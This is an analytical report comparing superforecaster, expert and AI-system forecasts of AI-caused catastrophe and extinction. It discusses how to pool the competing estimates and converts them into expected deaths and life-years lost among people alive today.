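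Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 people who had published on AI in October 2026, and 22.3% said AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is an easier standard than some. Even so, 22.3% is striking next to the 1% chance that superforecasters gave to Bostrom announcing AGI by 2030.

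### The superforecasters changed their minds about speed

By spring 2026, superforecasters had raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May, which repeated a question on this from the previous summer. The answers use a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, while the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

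The two groups now give similar dates for AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the useful desk work in every occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

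Those dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that chance included, the experts reach a 50% chance of AGI only in the late 2050s, and the superforecasters' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would declare AGI by 2050. Their estimate seems to have roughly doubled, although the two forecasts used different tests for AGI.

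On nearer-term questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Both groups expected AI to reach that success rate on tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR published a measurement of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, while people were still filling in the survey.

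If slow AI had been the superforecasters' main reason for low estimates of the risk, those estimates should have risen a lot by now.

### New estimates of an AI catastrophe

The risk estimates have risen only for the next few years. In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. It defined "catastrophe" almost exactly as the tournament had, so the results are comparable with the tournament's catastrophe figures. A Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr gives the medians for both groups.

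| Catastrophe caused by AI (medians) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, tournament, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, LEAP, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, tournament, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, LEAP, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 has hardly changed, even though they now expect AI to be more important and to arrive sooner. This fits the earlier evidence that they disagree with the experts mostly about how dangerous powerful AI would be. Their estimate for 2030 is ten times what it was and covers little more than half as many years, so the risk per year has risen nearly twentyfold. One in a thousand is still a small probability, but on the present-person view, almost all the deaths from an extinction by 2030 would count.

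The tournament's 12% and LEAP's 5% come from different groups of experts, so the drop does not show that AI experts have become less worried. The tournament's experts had volunteered to spend four months on threats to humanity. LEAP's experts signed up to answer questions about AI in general, and many of them do not work on AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. The lower figure supports the suspicion that the tournament attracted unusually worried experts, but it could also mean that economists and policy researchers know less about the danger. The published medians are not enough to separate these explanations.

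The gap between experts and superforecasters is much smaller in LEAP, the newer survey. The experts' median for 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters' in the tournament, and is about twice theirs in LEAP.

The 0.38% and 3% were for extinction, so these figures don't update them. In the tournament, superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 18% of their median for catastrophe, and AI experts' was 25%. If those shares still held, a crude conversion of LEAP's medians would give extinction risks of about 0.4% and 1.25%, respectively. But nobody on the panel gave those numbers, and a ratio of two medians may not match any one person's beliefs.

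Experts' estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports expert forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The corresponding estimates were 1% and 5% by 2050, and 0.08% and 1% by 2030. With rapid progress, experts attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI.

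A decision-maker who thinks the rapid scenario is under way should therefore use 10%, not 5%, as the experts' estimate. But that scenario requires robots as good as the best plumbers by 2030, and many people who expect AI to be excellent at mathematics and programming by then do not expect that. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten people into acting.

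The superforecasters expect AI to cause serious damage, but they doubt that it will kill hundreds of millions of people. They gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% among experts. The most common guesses about the cause were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

### Forecasts by AI systems

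In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing estimates by AI systems. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a web page that shows the median forecast of four leading language models. At launch, the forecast chance of a catastrophe caused by AI was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are more than twice those of LEAP's experts, about five to seven times those of its superforecasters, and very close to those the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022.

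That resemblance may not mean much. Language models are trained on human writing, which includes the tournament's results and years of argument about them, so their forecasts could partly reflect the experts' own. The four models' estimates for 2050 also varied widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%. All four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they probably share many of the same errors.

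In July 2026 the institute announced that the best AI systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing test of general forecasting skill. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, disputes this. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, points out that the human scores all date from a single exercise in 2024. The institute has to estimate how those people would do on today's questions, and that estimate gets less reliable every month.

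*The copier line* makes a different criticism, which applies to both people and machines. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters can see the current price. Of 527 forecasters on the test, 442 did worse than if they had copied that price, and none was demonstrably better. Two forecasters who stay near the market price will look equally good, even if one is more skilled.

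Live contests are more convincing. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems came first, second and fifth against hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, cautions that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

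*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a stricter test, in which ten professional forecasters from Metaculus answered the same questions as a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead had been 20 points.

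On questions that resolve within months, AI systems are now about as good as very good human forecasters. Nobody has tested either group over decades. The superforecasters' short-range record is now a weaker reason to prefer their estimates, because the best AI systems have a similar record and put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12.3%, compared with 2.4% for LEAP's superforecasters.

### Ten per cent within a decade

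The public heard much higher numbers in September 2026. On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, agreed with much of this. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes his post on the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he was not speaking for Anthropic and thinks the risk from existing models is low.

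The next day a BBC interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, about the same possibility. Hinton said that nobody knows how to estimate it but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*). He was responding to the interviewer's number rather than producing his own. A month earlier he had told CNN that the figure was between 10% and 20%, and that anyone giving such a probability was "really just making a wild guess". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes that remark and explains that people use "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for these estimates, to mean anything from extinction to losing control over society.

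The outcome being forecast matters as much as the probability, and it often changes when others report the estimate. Scribner says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at between 10% and 25%. In the post launching AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, includes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano among those backing Hubinger, but Christiano referred to a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and gave no probability.

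| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Christiano | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |
| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 (median) | Extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power | No date | 10% |

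Hubinger's estimate is extreme even among people who study AI. LEAP's median expert gives a 2% chance by 2050 to an event that would leave most people alive. Hubinger gives at least five times that chance to everyone dying, in less than half the time. He may well know things about unreleased systems that outsiders do not, but the staff who speak up are not a random sample of their companies. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with 12 current and former laboratory employees, including Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts it at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and says safety staff are overrepresented among them.

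The survey in the last row of the table is much broader. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. The results came out only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main ones. The median estimate for the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was about 18%.

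A small shift in opinion could have produced this doubling, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their answers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave 10% or more. If a couple of dozen of the 1,489 had answered a little lower, the median would have been below 10%. The wording mattered a great deal elsewhere in the survey too. Researchers' median date was 2042 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

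The researchers also disagreed widely around their median of 10%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and doubts that an outsider can learn much from a field so divided. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found similar disagreement when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI will cause extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put it at 60% to 80%. Others said the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said nobody knows enough to give a number.

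## Which estimate should a decision-maker use?

A minister or donor faced with such divided opinion can use the superforecasters' figure, use the experts', combine the two, or conclude that none of these numbers is fit to act on.

### Deferring to one group

The case for the superforecasters is that they have put probabilities on many events and found out how often they were wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) want policymakers to ignore both figures, but even they argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that anyone who must rely on one should choose the superforecasters', because past research found that experts in a subject forecast worse than people trained to combine information and guard against bias.

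That research mostly concerned political and economic events a year or two ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the tournament's resolved questions, but that the superforecasters did worse on those about AI.

Superforecasters were also less likely than experts to have come to the subject because it frightened them, but who agreed to take part could have skewed both groups' estimates. Karger told Rodriguez that three superforecasters turned down his invitation because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Those who accepted may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general, which would make their 0.38% estimate too high. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them, which would make the experts' 3% estimate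 too low.

AI is changing quickly, and a good forecasting record from ordinary times may be little help with something only specialists understand. This is a good reason to trust experts on how soon powerful AI will arrive. But the two groups disagree mainly about what powerful AI would do once it existed, and nobody has experience of that. It is also unclear how much technical knowledge the tournament's AI experts had. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he dealt with, though he met only a small fraction of them.

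Neither group has a good enough record to justify adopting its figure and giving the other's no weight. Karger adds that the true risk may not lie between the two figures. Hardly any research shows whether people can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, and both groups' estimates could be far too high or far too low.

### Combining the two estimates

The simplest way to combine probabilities is a weighted arithmetic mean. If *w* is the weight on the experts, the pooled probability is

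(1 − *w*) × 0.38% + *w* × 3%.

The main alternative is a weighted geometric mean of odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The superforecasters' 0.38% is odds of about 1 to 262, and the experts' 3% is about 1 to 32. The method raises each group's odds to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and converts the product back into a probability. With equal weights, the mean is the square root of the product of the two odds, which is about 1 to 92, or 1.07%.

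| Weight on superforecasters | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Share of the arithmetic mean that comes from the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.51% | 0.42% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.64% | 0.47% | 47% |
| 80% | 0.90% | 0.58% | 66% |
| 50% | 1.69% | 1.07% | 89% |
| 20% | 2.48% | 1.99% | 97% |

The arithmetic mean is the right rule for someone who thinks that one of the groups is right, can't tell which, and weights each estimate by how likely that group is to be right. Suppose two engineers inspect a bridge. One gives it a 10% chance of collapsing this year, the other gives it one in a billion, and you know only that one of them has misread the plans. If each is equally likely to have made the mistake, the chance of a collapse is about 5%, which is high enough to justify staying off the bridge. The geometric mean of odds gives about one in 95,000, which would wrongly suggest that the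 bridge is safe enough to cross.

The geometric mean is suitable when both groups have studied the same evidence and each has interpreted it with some random error. Averaging their estimates then cancels part of the error. Taking the geometric mean of the odds also treats an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low as equally large errors.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives a formal reason to prefer the geometric mean when information is shared. If everyone learns the same new fact, it shouldn't matter whether they revise their estimates before or after combining them. Suppose the new fact makes the odds of extinction ten times higher. Revising the estimates and then taking their equally weighted arithmetic mean gives 13.6%, while averaging first and then revising gives 14.7%. The geometric mean gives 9.8% in either order.

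*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that arithmetic means of forecasts are under-confident, meaning less extreme than the forecasters' combined information justifies. *Support for Geometric Pooling* argues that the geometric mean better reflects the forecasters' total evidence, even if they start from different assumptions.

Both rules always give an answer between the two estimates, which is a mistake if each group knows things that the other does not. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who each find separate evidence for the same event and each arrive at 90%. Their combined evidence supports a higher figure. The rule for this case multiplies probabilities, and using it requires knowing what everyone believed before finding their own evidence. It would give about 10.5% if superforecasters and AI experts had all started at 0.1%, but about 0.1% if they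 had all started at 10%. Nobody recorded a common starting point, and the groups can't have had much private evidence left after four months of arguing with each other.

The arithmetic mean is the better choice here, even though shared evidence seems to point to the geometric mean. The two groups disagree because one assumes survival unless something goes wrong and the other assumes disaster unless something goes right. Splitting the difference between these assumptions doesn't cancel out random errors, as it would with thermometer readings, and one of the assumptions is probably a bad way to think about AI. Dietrich and List do say that arithmetic pooling is easier to defend as a fair compromise than as the best use of evidence, but they are discussing a group forming a joint opinion, not a minister deciding which of two groups to believe.

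Under the arithmetic rule, the higher estimate supplies most of the expected loss unless the experts get very little weight. The two groups contribute equally when *w*, the experts' weight, is 0.38 ÷ 3.38, or about 11%. For the superforecasters' estimate to contribute more, a decision-maker must be at least 89% confident that they, rather than the experts, are right. Someone who trusts the superforecasters four times as much as the experts gets a combined estimate of 0.90%, more than double the superforecasters' own.

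This also makes the arithmetic mean easy to abuse. Giving 1% of the weight to a person who thinks extinction has a 50% chance adds half a percentage point to the average, which is more than the superforecasters' entire estimate. The weights have to reflect how likely the decision-maker thinks each person is to be right. If a minister gives every well-known name a little weight out of courtesy, the highest estimates will largely determine the average.

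A similar effect occurs within each group, but the medians don't show it. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. Even if every expert had given the lowest answer that fits the published quartiles, their mean would be about 3.8%. So someone who thinks any of the 29 might be right, and has no idea which, should use a figure above 3% for the group.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, objects to relying on averages at all. He puts the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, because a few very dangerous possibilities pull the average up. On the essay's preferred presentation, we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. When a commenter on the forum version objected to its confidence in geometric means, the reply accepted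 that there was a reasonable argument for simple means too. Bates may be right that the typical possibility is fairly safe, but that doesn't help someone counting expected deaths, because most of those deaths are in the few very dangerous possibilities.

Newer data would lower the pooled figure somewhat. The crude conversion of LEAP's 2026 medians gave extinction risks of 0.4% and 1.25%, which have an arithmetic mean of about 0.8%. Someone unsure who is right could therefore reasonably use a figure between 0.8% and 1.7%.

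### How far should the tournament move a reader?

Anyone who already has an opinion must weigh a third estimate alongside those of the superforecasters and the experts. Scott Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% before he saw the tournament's results, and in his essay on them he considers how far to change his estimate. One view is that he should take the results into account and report whatever probability then seems right to him. The other is that he should defer, because he wishes that people who reject expert opinion on vaccines or the moon landings would do the same.

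He settled on 20% to 25%. If that is an arithmetic mean of his earlier estimate and a tournament group's median, the tournament gets between a quarter and just over two-fifths of the weight, depending on the group. He didn't move further mainly because of McCluskey's account of the debates. He had been tempted to defer to unspecified "experts", but he had heard their arguments before and thought them poor. He also pointed out that the superforecasters and the experts had each seen the other group's estimate and kept their own, so he was only following their example.

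Finding a mistake in someone's reasoning is a legitimate reason to discount their answer, but almost everyone in this dispute thinks they have found one. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration could describe each other's arguments accurately and still found them unconvincing.

Alexander also considers the compromise of acting on the consensus while still reporting one's private estimate, so that people who average opinions don't count the same ones twice. Such double counting was a problem in the tournament. Karger remembers an expert who based a forecast on the numbers in Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. Acting on the consensus is good advice for someone spending other people's money, such as a minister, whose own hunch about AI has no track record.

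### The case for using neither

Narayanan and Kapoor think any pooled figure would just be an average of guesses. When they reissued their essay in October 2026, they wrote in the introduction that the estimates in circulation were no more rigorous than those of two years earlier. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

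One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as car insurers do with accidents. Forecasters have tried comparing AI with the extinction of animal species and with the Industrial Revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can't learn from either whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should happen. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

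The remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's good record, but according to the essay, ordinary records can't reveal whether someone exaggerates very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the exact true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they answered separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million questions before the better forecaster could be expected to score better on one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion on the Brier score.

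Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions obscures the difference in skill. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. It is also easier to distinguish 3% from 0.38% than 1% from one in a million. If 100 unrelated events each had a 3% chance of happening, the chance that none happened would be only about 5%, so seeing none would be strong evidence against the higher number. But nobody has 100 unrelated events that resemble extinction from AI. The tournament has only 38 resolved questions across all subjects, so the objection stands.

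Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. The logarithmic scoring rule, which Metaculus uses, infinitely penalizes a forecaster for calling an event impossible if it then happens, but barely penalizes exaggerating a tiny risk. Forecasters who are considering a wide range of probabilities therefore have an incentive to report one from the upper part. This explanation doesn't fit the tournament well, because participants weren't paid for the answers behind the 0.38% and 3% estimates, though habits picked up elsewhere could have had some effect.

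Part of their conclusion is that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that "a panel of forecasters said 3%" doesn't provide one. Karger and colleagues, who organised the tournament, admit part of this. They wrote in 2022 that forecasting tournaments are misaligned with the aim of producing existential risk forecasts that anyone can act on. Karger has also said that officials find it hard to rely on a number from a black box, and easier to rely on an analyst who can explain what is driving it.

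Hanania reaches a similar position by a shorter route: outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, and these experts don't.

Tim Harford, in a September 2026 *Financial Times* column, is more concerned with what people do with the numbers. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have been useless to the company. Harford asks whether exchanging probabilities of doom is a good way to begin a serious conversation about regulating AI, or a good way to avoid one.

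### Deciding without a number you trust

A decision-maker who rejects all of these estimates still has to set a budget. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus product manager's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that people who decline to give a number still rely on one. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and that governments should choose policies suited to a range of estimates. The product manager asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean.

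Budgets contain hidden estimates too. Suppose a minister who would pay $1 million to save a life rejects a $1 billion programme that would remove a tenth of the risk of everyone dying in the near future. To be worth its cost, the programme has to save 1,000 lives on average, and it would do that if the risk were only about one in 800,000. The minister must either think the risk is smaller than that or doubt that the programme would work. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

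The reply is less convincing on forecasting's successes. Its main example is the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February, while commentators confidently said there would be no war. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast was impressive, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitics. They also object only to using forecasts in public policy, and say forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. A donor can therefore agree with most of their essay and still use the risk estimates.

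A decision-maker who doubts the numbers can keep the whole range. The survey *Opinion Pooling* treats this as a way of combining opinions in its own right, with the group's view represented by a set of probabilities instead of a single figure. Karger similarly suggested to Rodriguez running the calculation with 0.3% and again with 3% to see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the decision-maker doesn't need to settle who is right. Rodriguez offered economist Matt Clancy's study of whether scientific progress does more good than harm as a case where the answer depends heavily on which group's forecasts one uses.

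Every proposal has a break-even probability, the level of risk at which its benefits equal its costs. If that level is below 0.38%, both groups' estimates support the proposal, and if it is above 3%, neither does. The choice between superforecasters and experts matters only for proposals in between, for which a pooled estimate of around 1% is a sensible starting point.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose a stricter test, that a policy should do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay replied that the risk is uncertain and could also be high, so a policy should hold up in that case too. This objection has merit, because a policy can pass the stricter test by being too weak to affect extinction risk, and choosing only such policies relies on the lowest estimates being right.

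### A forecast is not the effect of an action

Forecasters in the tournament estimated how likely AI is to cause extinction, allowing for whatever safety work and regulation people carry out. Even a perfect forecast of that risk would not show how much additional safety work would reduce it, which someone deciding whether to fund that work needs to know.

Let *a* be the chance that the work happens, *r*₁ the risk if it does and *r*₀ the risk if it doesn't. The forecast is then

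*p* = *a* *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) *r*₀,

while the benefit of the work is *r*₀ − *r*₁. A single value of *p* can't determine both risks. Take a superforecaster who gives 0.38% and is 90% sure that a serious safety effort will happen. If that person thinks the effort would remove all the danger, they must put the risk without it at 3.8%, which is higher than the experts' headline figure. If they think it would achieve nothing, the risk is 0.38% either way. The first person should be one of safety work's keenest supporters and the second should see no point in it, and their forecasts are identical.

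Forecasters take future precautions into account, as three of the concerned participants did when they lowered their estimates in 2023. A commenter on Hanania's article makes the same point about optimists, some of whom may be calm because they expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous systems. It would be circular to use their low estimates to argue that governments needn't act.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor compares this with asteroids. If astronomers were certain that we could deflect any large asteroid, they could truthfully put the chance of extinction by asteroid at almost zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection programme because of that estimate. It is easy to say what would happen if people did nothing about asteroids, but AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them sell. Probabilities still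 have some use here, although the reader concludes that they have none. One can compare the world with a particular programme to the world without it, even if "no safety work at all" is too unrealistic to consider.

A conditional forecast, such as the risk of extinction if governments pass strict AI laws, doesn't by itself show whether the laws would raise or lower that risk. Alexander (2026) explains why in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Forecasters might say that the American economy is more likely to be weak in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026, either because Democratic policies harm the economy or because an already weak economy would help the Democrats win. Similarly, governments might pass strict AI laws mainly if an AI system had already killed many people. Forecasters could then correctly say that extinction is more likely if the laws pass, even if the laws would reduce the risk.

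The same caution applies to LEAP's two scenarios. The experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. A law that slowed AI down would not necessarily reduce the risk by eight percentage points. Progress could be slow because the technology is harder to develop than people think, which is a different situation from a government holding back technology that already works.

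In principle, a forecaster can estimate the effect of an action by making many conditional forecasts that hold every other relevant factor fixed. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people but manageable for an AI system. Alexander reports that at least one company already tries something like this. About a year earlier, however, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what happens.

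Nobody can rerun history with and without a safety programme, so estimates of what one would achieve will depend on judgment even more than the 0.38% and 3% estimates of extinction risk do. Two people who agree exactly on that risk can still disagree by a factor of 100 about how much of it a given sum of money would remove. That disagreement matters more for a budget than the factor of eight between the two medians.

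## How many people alive today would be expected to die under each estimate?

Multiplying the chance of extinction by the world's population gives a quick estimate of expected deaths. With eight billion people, that is about 30 million under the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate and 240 million under the experts' 3%. Safety work beyond what the forecasters already expected can prevent at most this many expected deaths.

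These figures are averages over two very different outcomes. Someone who gives 0.38% thinks AI almost certainly won't cause extinction, but would kill practically everyone if it did. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so the lower estimate equals about six months of ordinary deaths, and the higher one nearly four years.

On the present-person view, both totals are too high. They include everyone alive now, even for an extinction in 2099, but most of those people will have died of something else by then. At 2026 death rates, a 30-year-old, who is close to the world's median age of 31, has a 95% chance of living to 50, a 52% chance of living to 80 and a 1.5% chance of living to 100, according to GeoRank, a website that publishes life tables based on United Nations data. An extinction in 2076 would therefore kill about half of today's 30-year-olds, and one in 2096 would kill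 hardly any of them.

### Today's people in 2030, 2050 and 2100

A better total would account for how many people alive today will still be alive at each of the tournament's three dates. The calculation below is this report's own and combines the tournament's medians with United Nations population projections.

The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* estimates that the world had 8.2 billion people in 2024. The population grows by about 70 million a year (Population Institute, 2025), so about 8.3 billion people are alive now. The number of them still alive at a later date is the projected population minus everyone born after today.

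- **2030.** The UN expects 8.5 billion people. At about 130 million births a year, roughly 0.5 billion of them will have been born after today, which leaves 8.0 billion.
- **2050.** The UN expects 9.6 billion people, and those under 24 will have been born after today. About 2.3 billion will be children, according to Global Issues' *Future of Children in 2050 Will Be Shaped Through Global Trends* (2024), which reports UNICEF's projections. The number aged 15 to 24 is 1.3 billion now, according to UN DESA (2026), and UN DESA's *Ten key messages* (2019) has it peaking at just under 1.4 billion around 2065. That is about 135 million people for each year of age, so those aged 18 to 23 add 0.8 billion. Subtracting both groups leaves 6.5 billion.
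- **2100.** The UN expects 10.2 billion people, and the youngest of today's people will be about 74. Pew Research Center's *5 facts about how the world’s population is expected to change* gives 2.4 billion people aged 65 or over. Global Issues' *The Profound Rise of the Elderly* (2025) gives the share aged 80 or over as 9.3%, or 0.95 billion. About 0.55 billion of the people in between should be 74 or older, which makes 1.5 billion in all.

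| Billions of people | Now | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 8.3 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| Born after today | 0 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Alive today and still living | 8.3 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

### Expected deaths by period

The expected deaths in each period are the risk added in that period multiplied by the average number of today's people alive during it. Between 2050 and 2100, for example, the number of today's people still alive falls from 6.5 billion to 1.5 billion, an average of 4.0 billion. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk rises by 0.35 percentage points over the same period, from 0.03% to 0.38%, which gives 14 million expected deaths.

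| Period | Today's people alive (average) | Risk added, superforecasters | Expected deaths | Risk added, AI experts | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 8.15 billion | 0.0001% | 8,000 | 0.02% | 1.6 million |
| 2030 to 2050 | 7.25 billion | 0.0299% | 2.2 million | 1.08% | 78 million |
| 2050 to 2100 | 4.0 billion | 0.35% | 14 million | 1.9% | 76 million |
| Total | | 0.38% | 16 million | 3% | 156 million |

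(The tournament's first period began in 2022, and four of its eight years have passed without an extinction. Leaving those years out would barely change the totals.)

The correction removes nearly half of the superforecasters' expected deaths but only a little over a third of the experts', because the superforecasters place more of their risk after 2050 (about 92%, compared with about 63% for the experts). The experts' risk estimate was eight times the superforecasters', but after the correction it implies nearly ten times as many expected deaths among people alive now.

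Half of the deaths implied by the experts' estimate would come before 2050. For the superforecasters, the share is about one in seven.

The arithmetic mean of the two totals is 86 million expected deaths. Giving the superforecasters four times the experts' weight lowers it to 44 million, and the experts' estimate accounts for more than two-thirds of that.

### Years of life

Counting deaths gives a death at 35 the same weight as a death at 85. Many health economists count years of life lost instead, which makes timing matter more, because superforecasters place most of the risk at a time when people alive today will be old.

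The population figures above also give the average number of years that today's people will have left at any date. This is the sum of the numbers still alive in each later year, divided by the number alive at that date. For the years after 2100, the calculation uses Global Issues' figure of 11 years for life expectancy at 80 by then. The average is about 47 years now, 45 in 2030, 33 in 2050 and 11 in 2100. The current figure is close to GeoRank's 48 years for a 30-year-old.

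Fewer of today's people are alive at the end of each period than at the start. Allowing for this, the average person killed in the first period would lose 46 years of life, compared with 40 in the second and 24 in the third.

| Period | Years lost per death | Superforecasters, life-years lost | AI experts, life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 46 | 0.4 million | 75 million |
| 2030 to 2050 | 40 | 86 million | 3.1 billion |
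| 2050 to 2100 | 24 | 335 million | 1.8 billion |
| Total | | About 420 million | About 5 billion |

With the correction for timing, the experts' total is about 12 times the superforecasters'. The correction removes almost three-quarters of the superforecasters' total, which would otherwise be about 1.5 billion life-years, and a little under three-fifths of the experts', which would otherwise be about 12 billion.

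Adjusting for health would widen the gap further, because the years lost in a late extinction would on average be less healthy. GeoRank reports that a newborn can expect 62 of 74 years in full health, while a 60-year-old can expect 14 of about 22 remaining years.

### How far could the correction be wrong?

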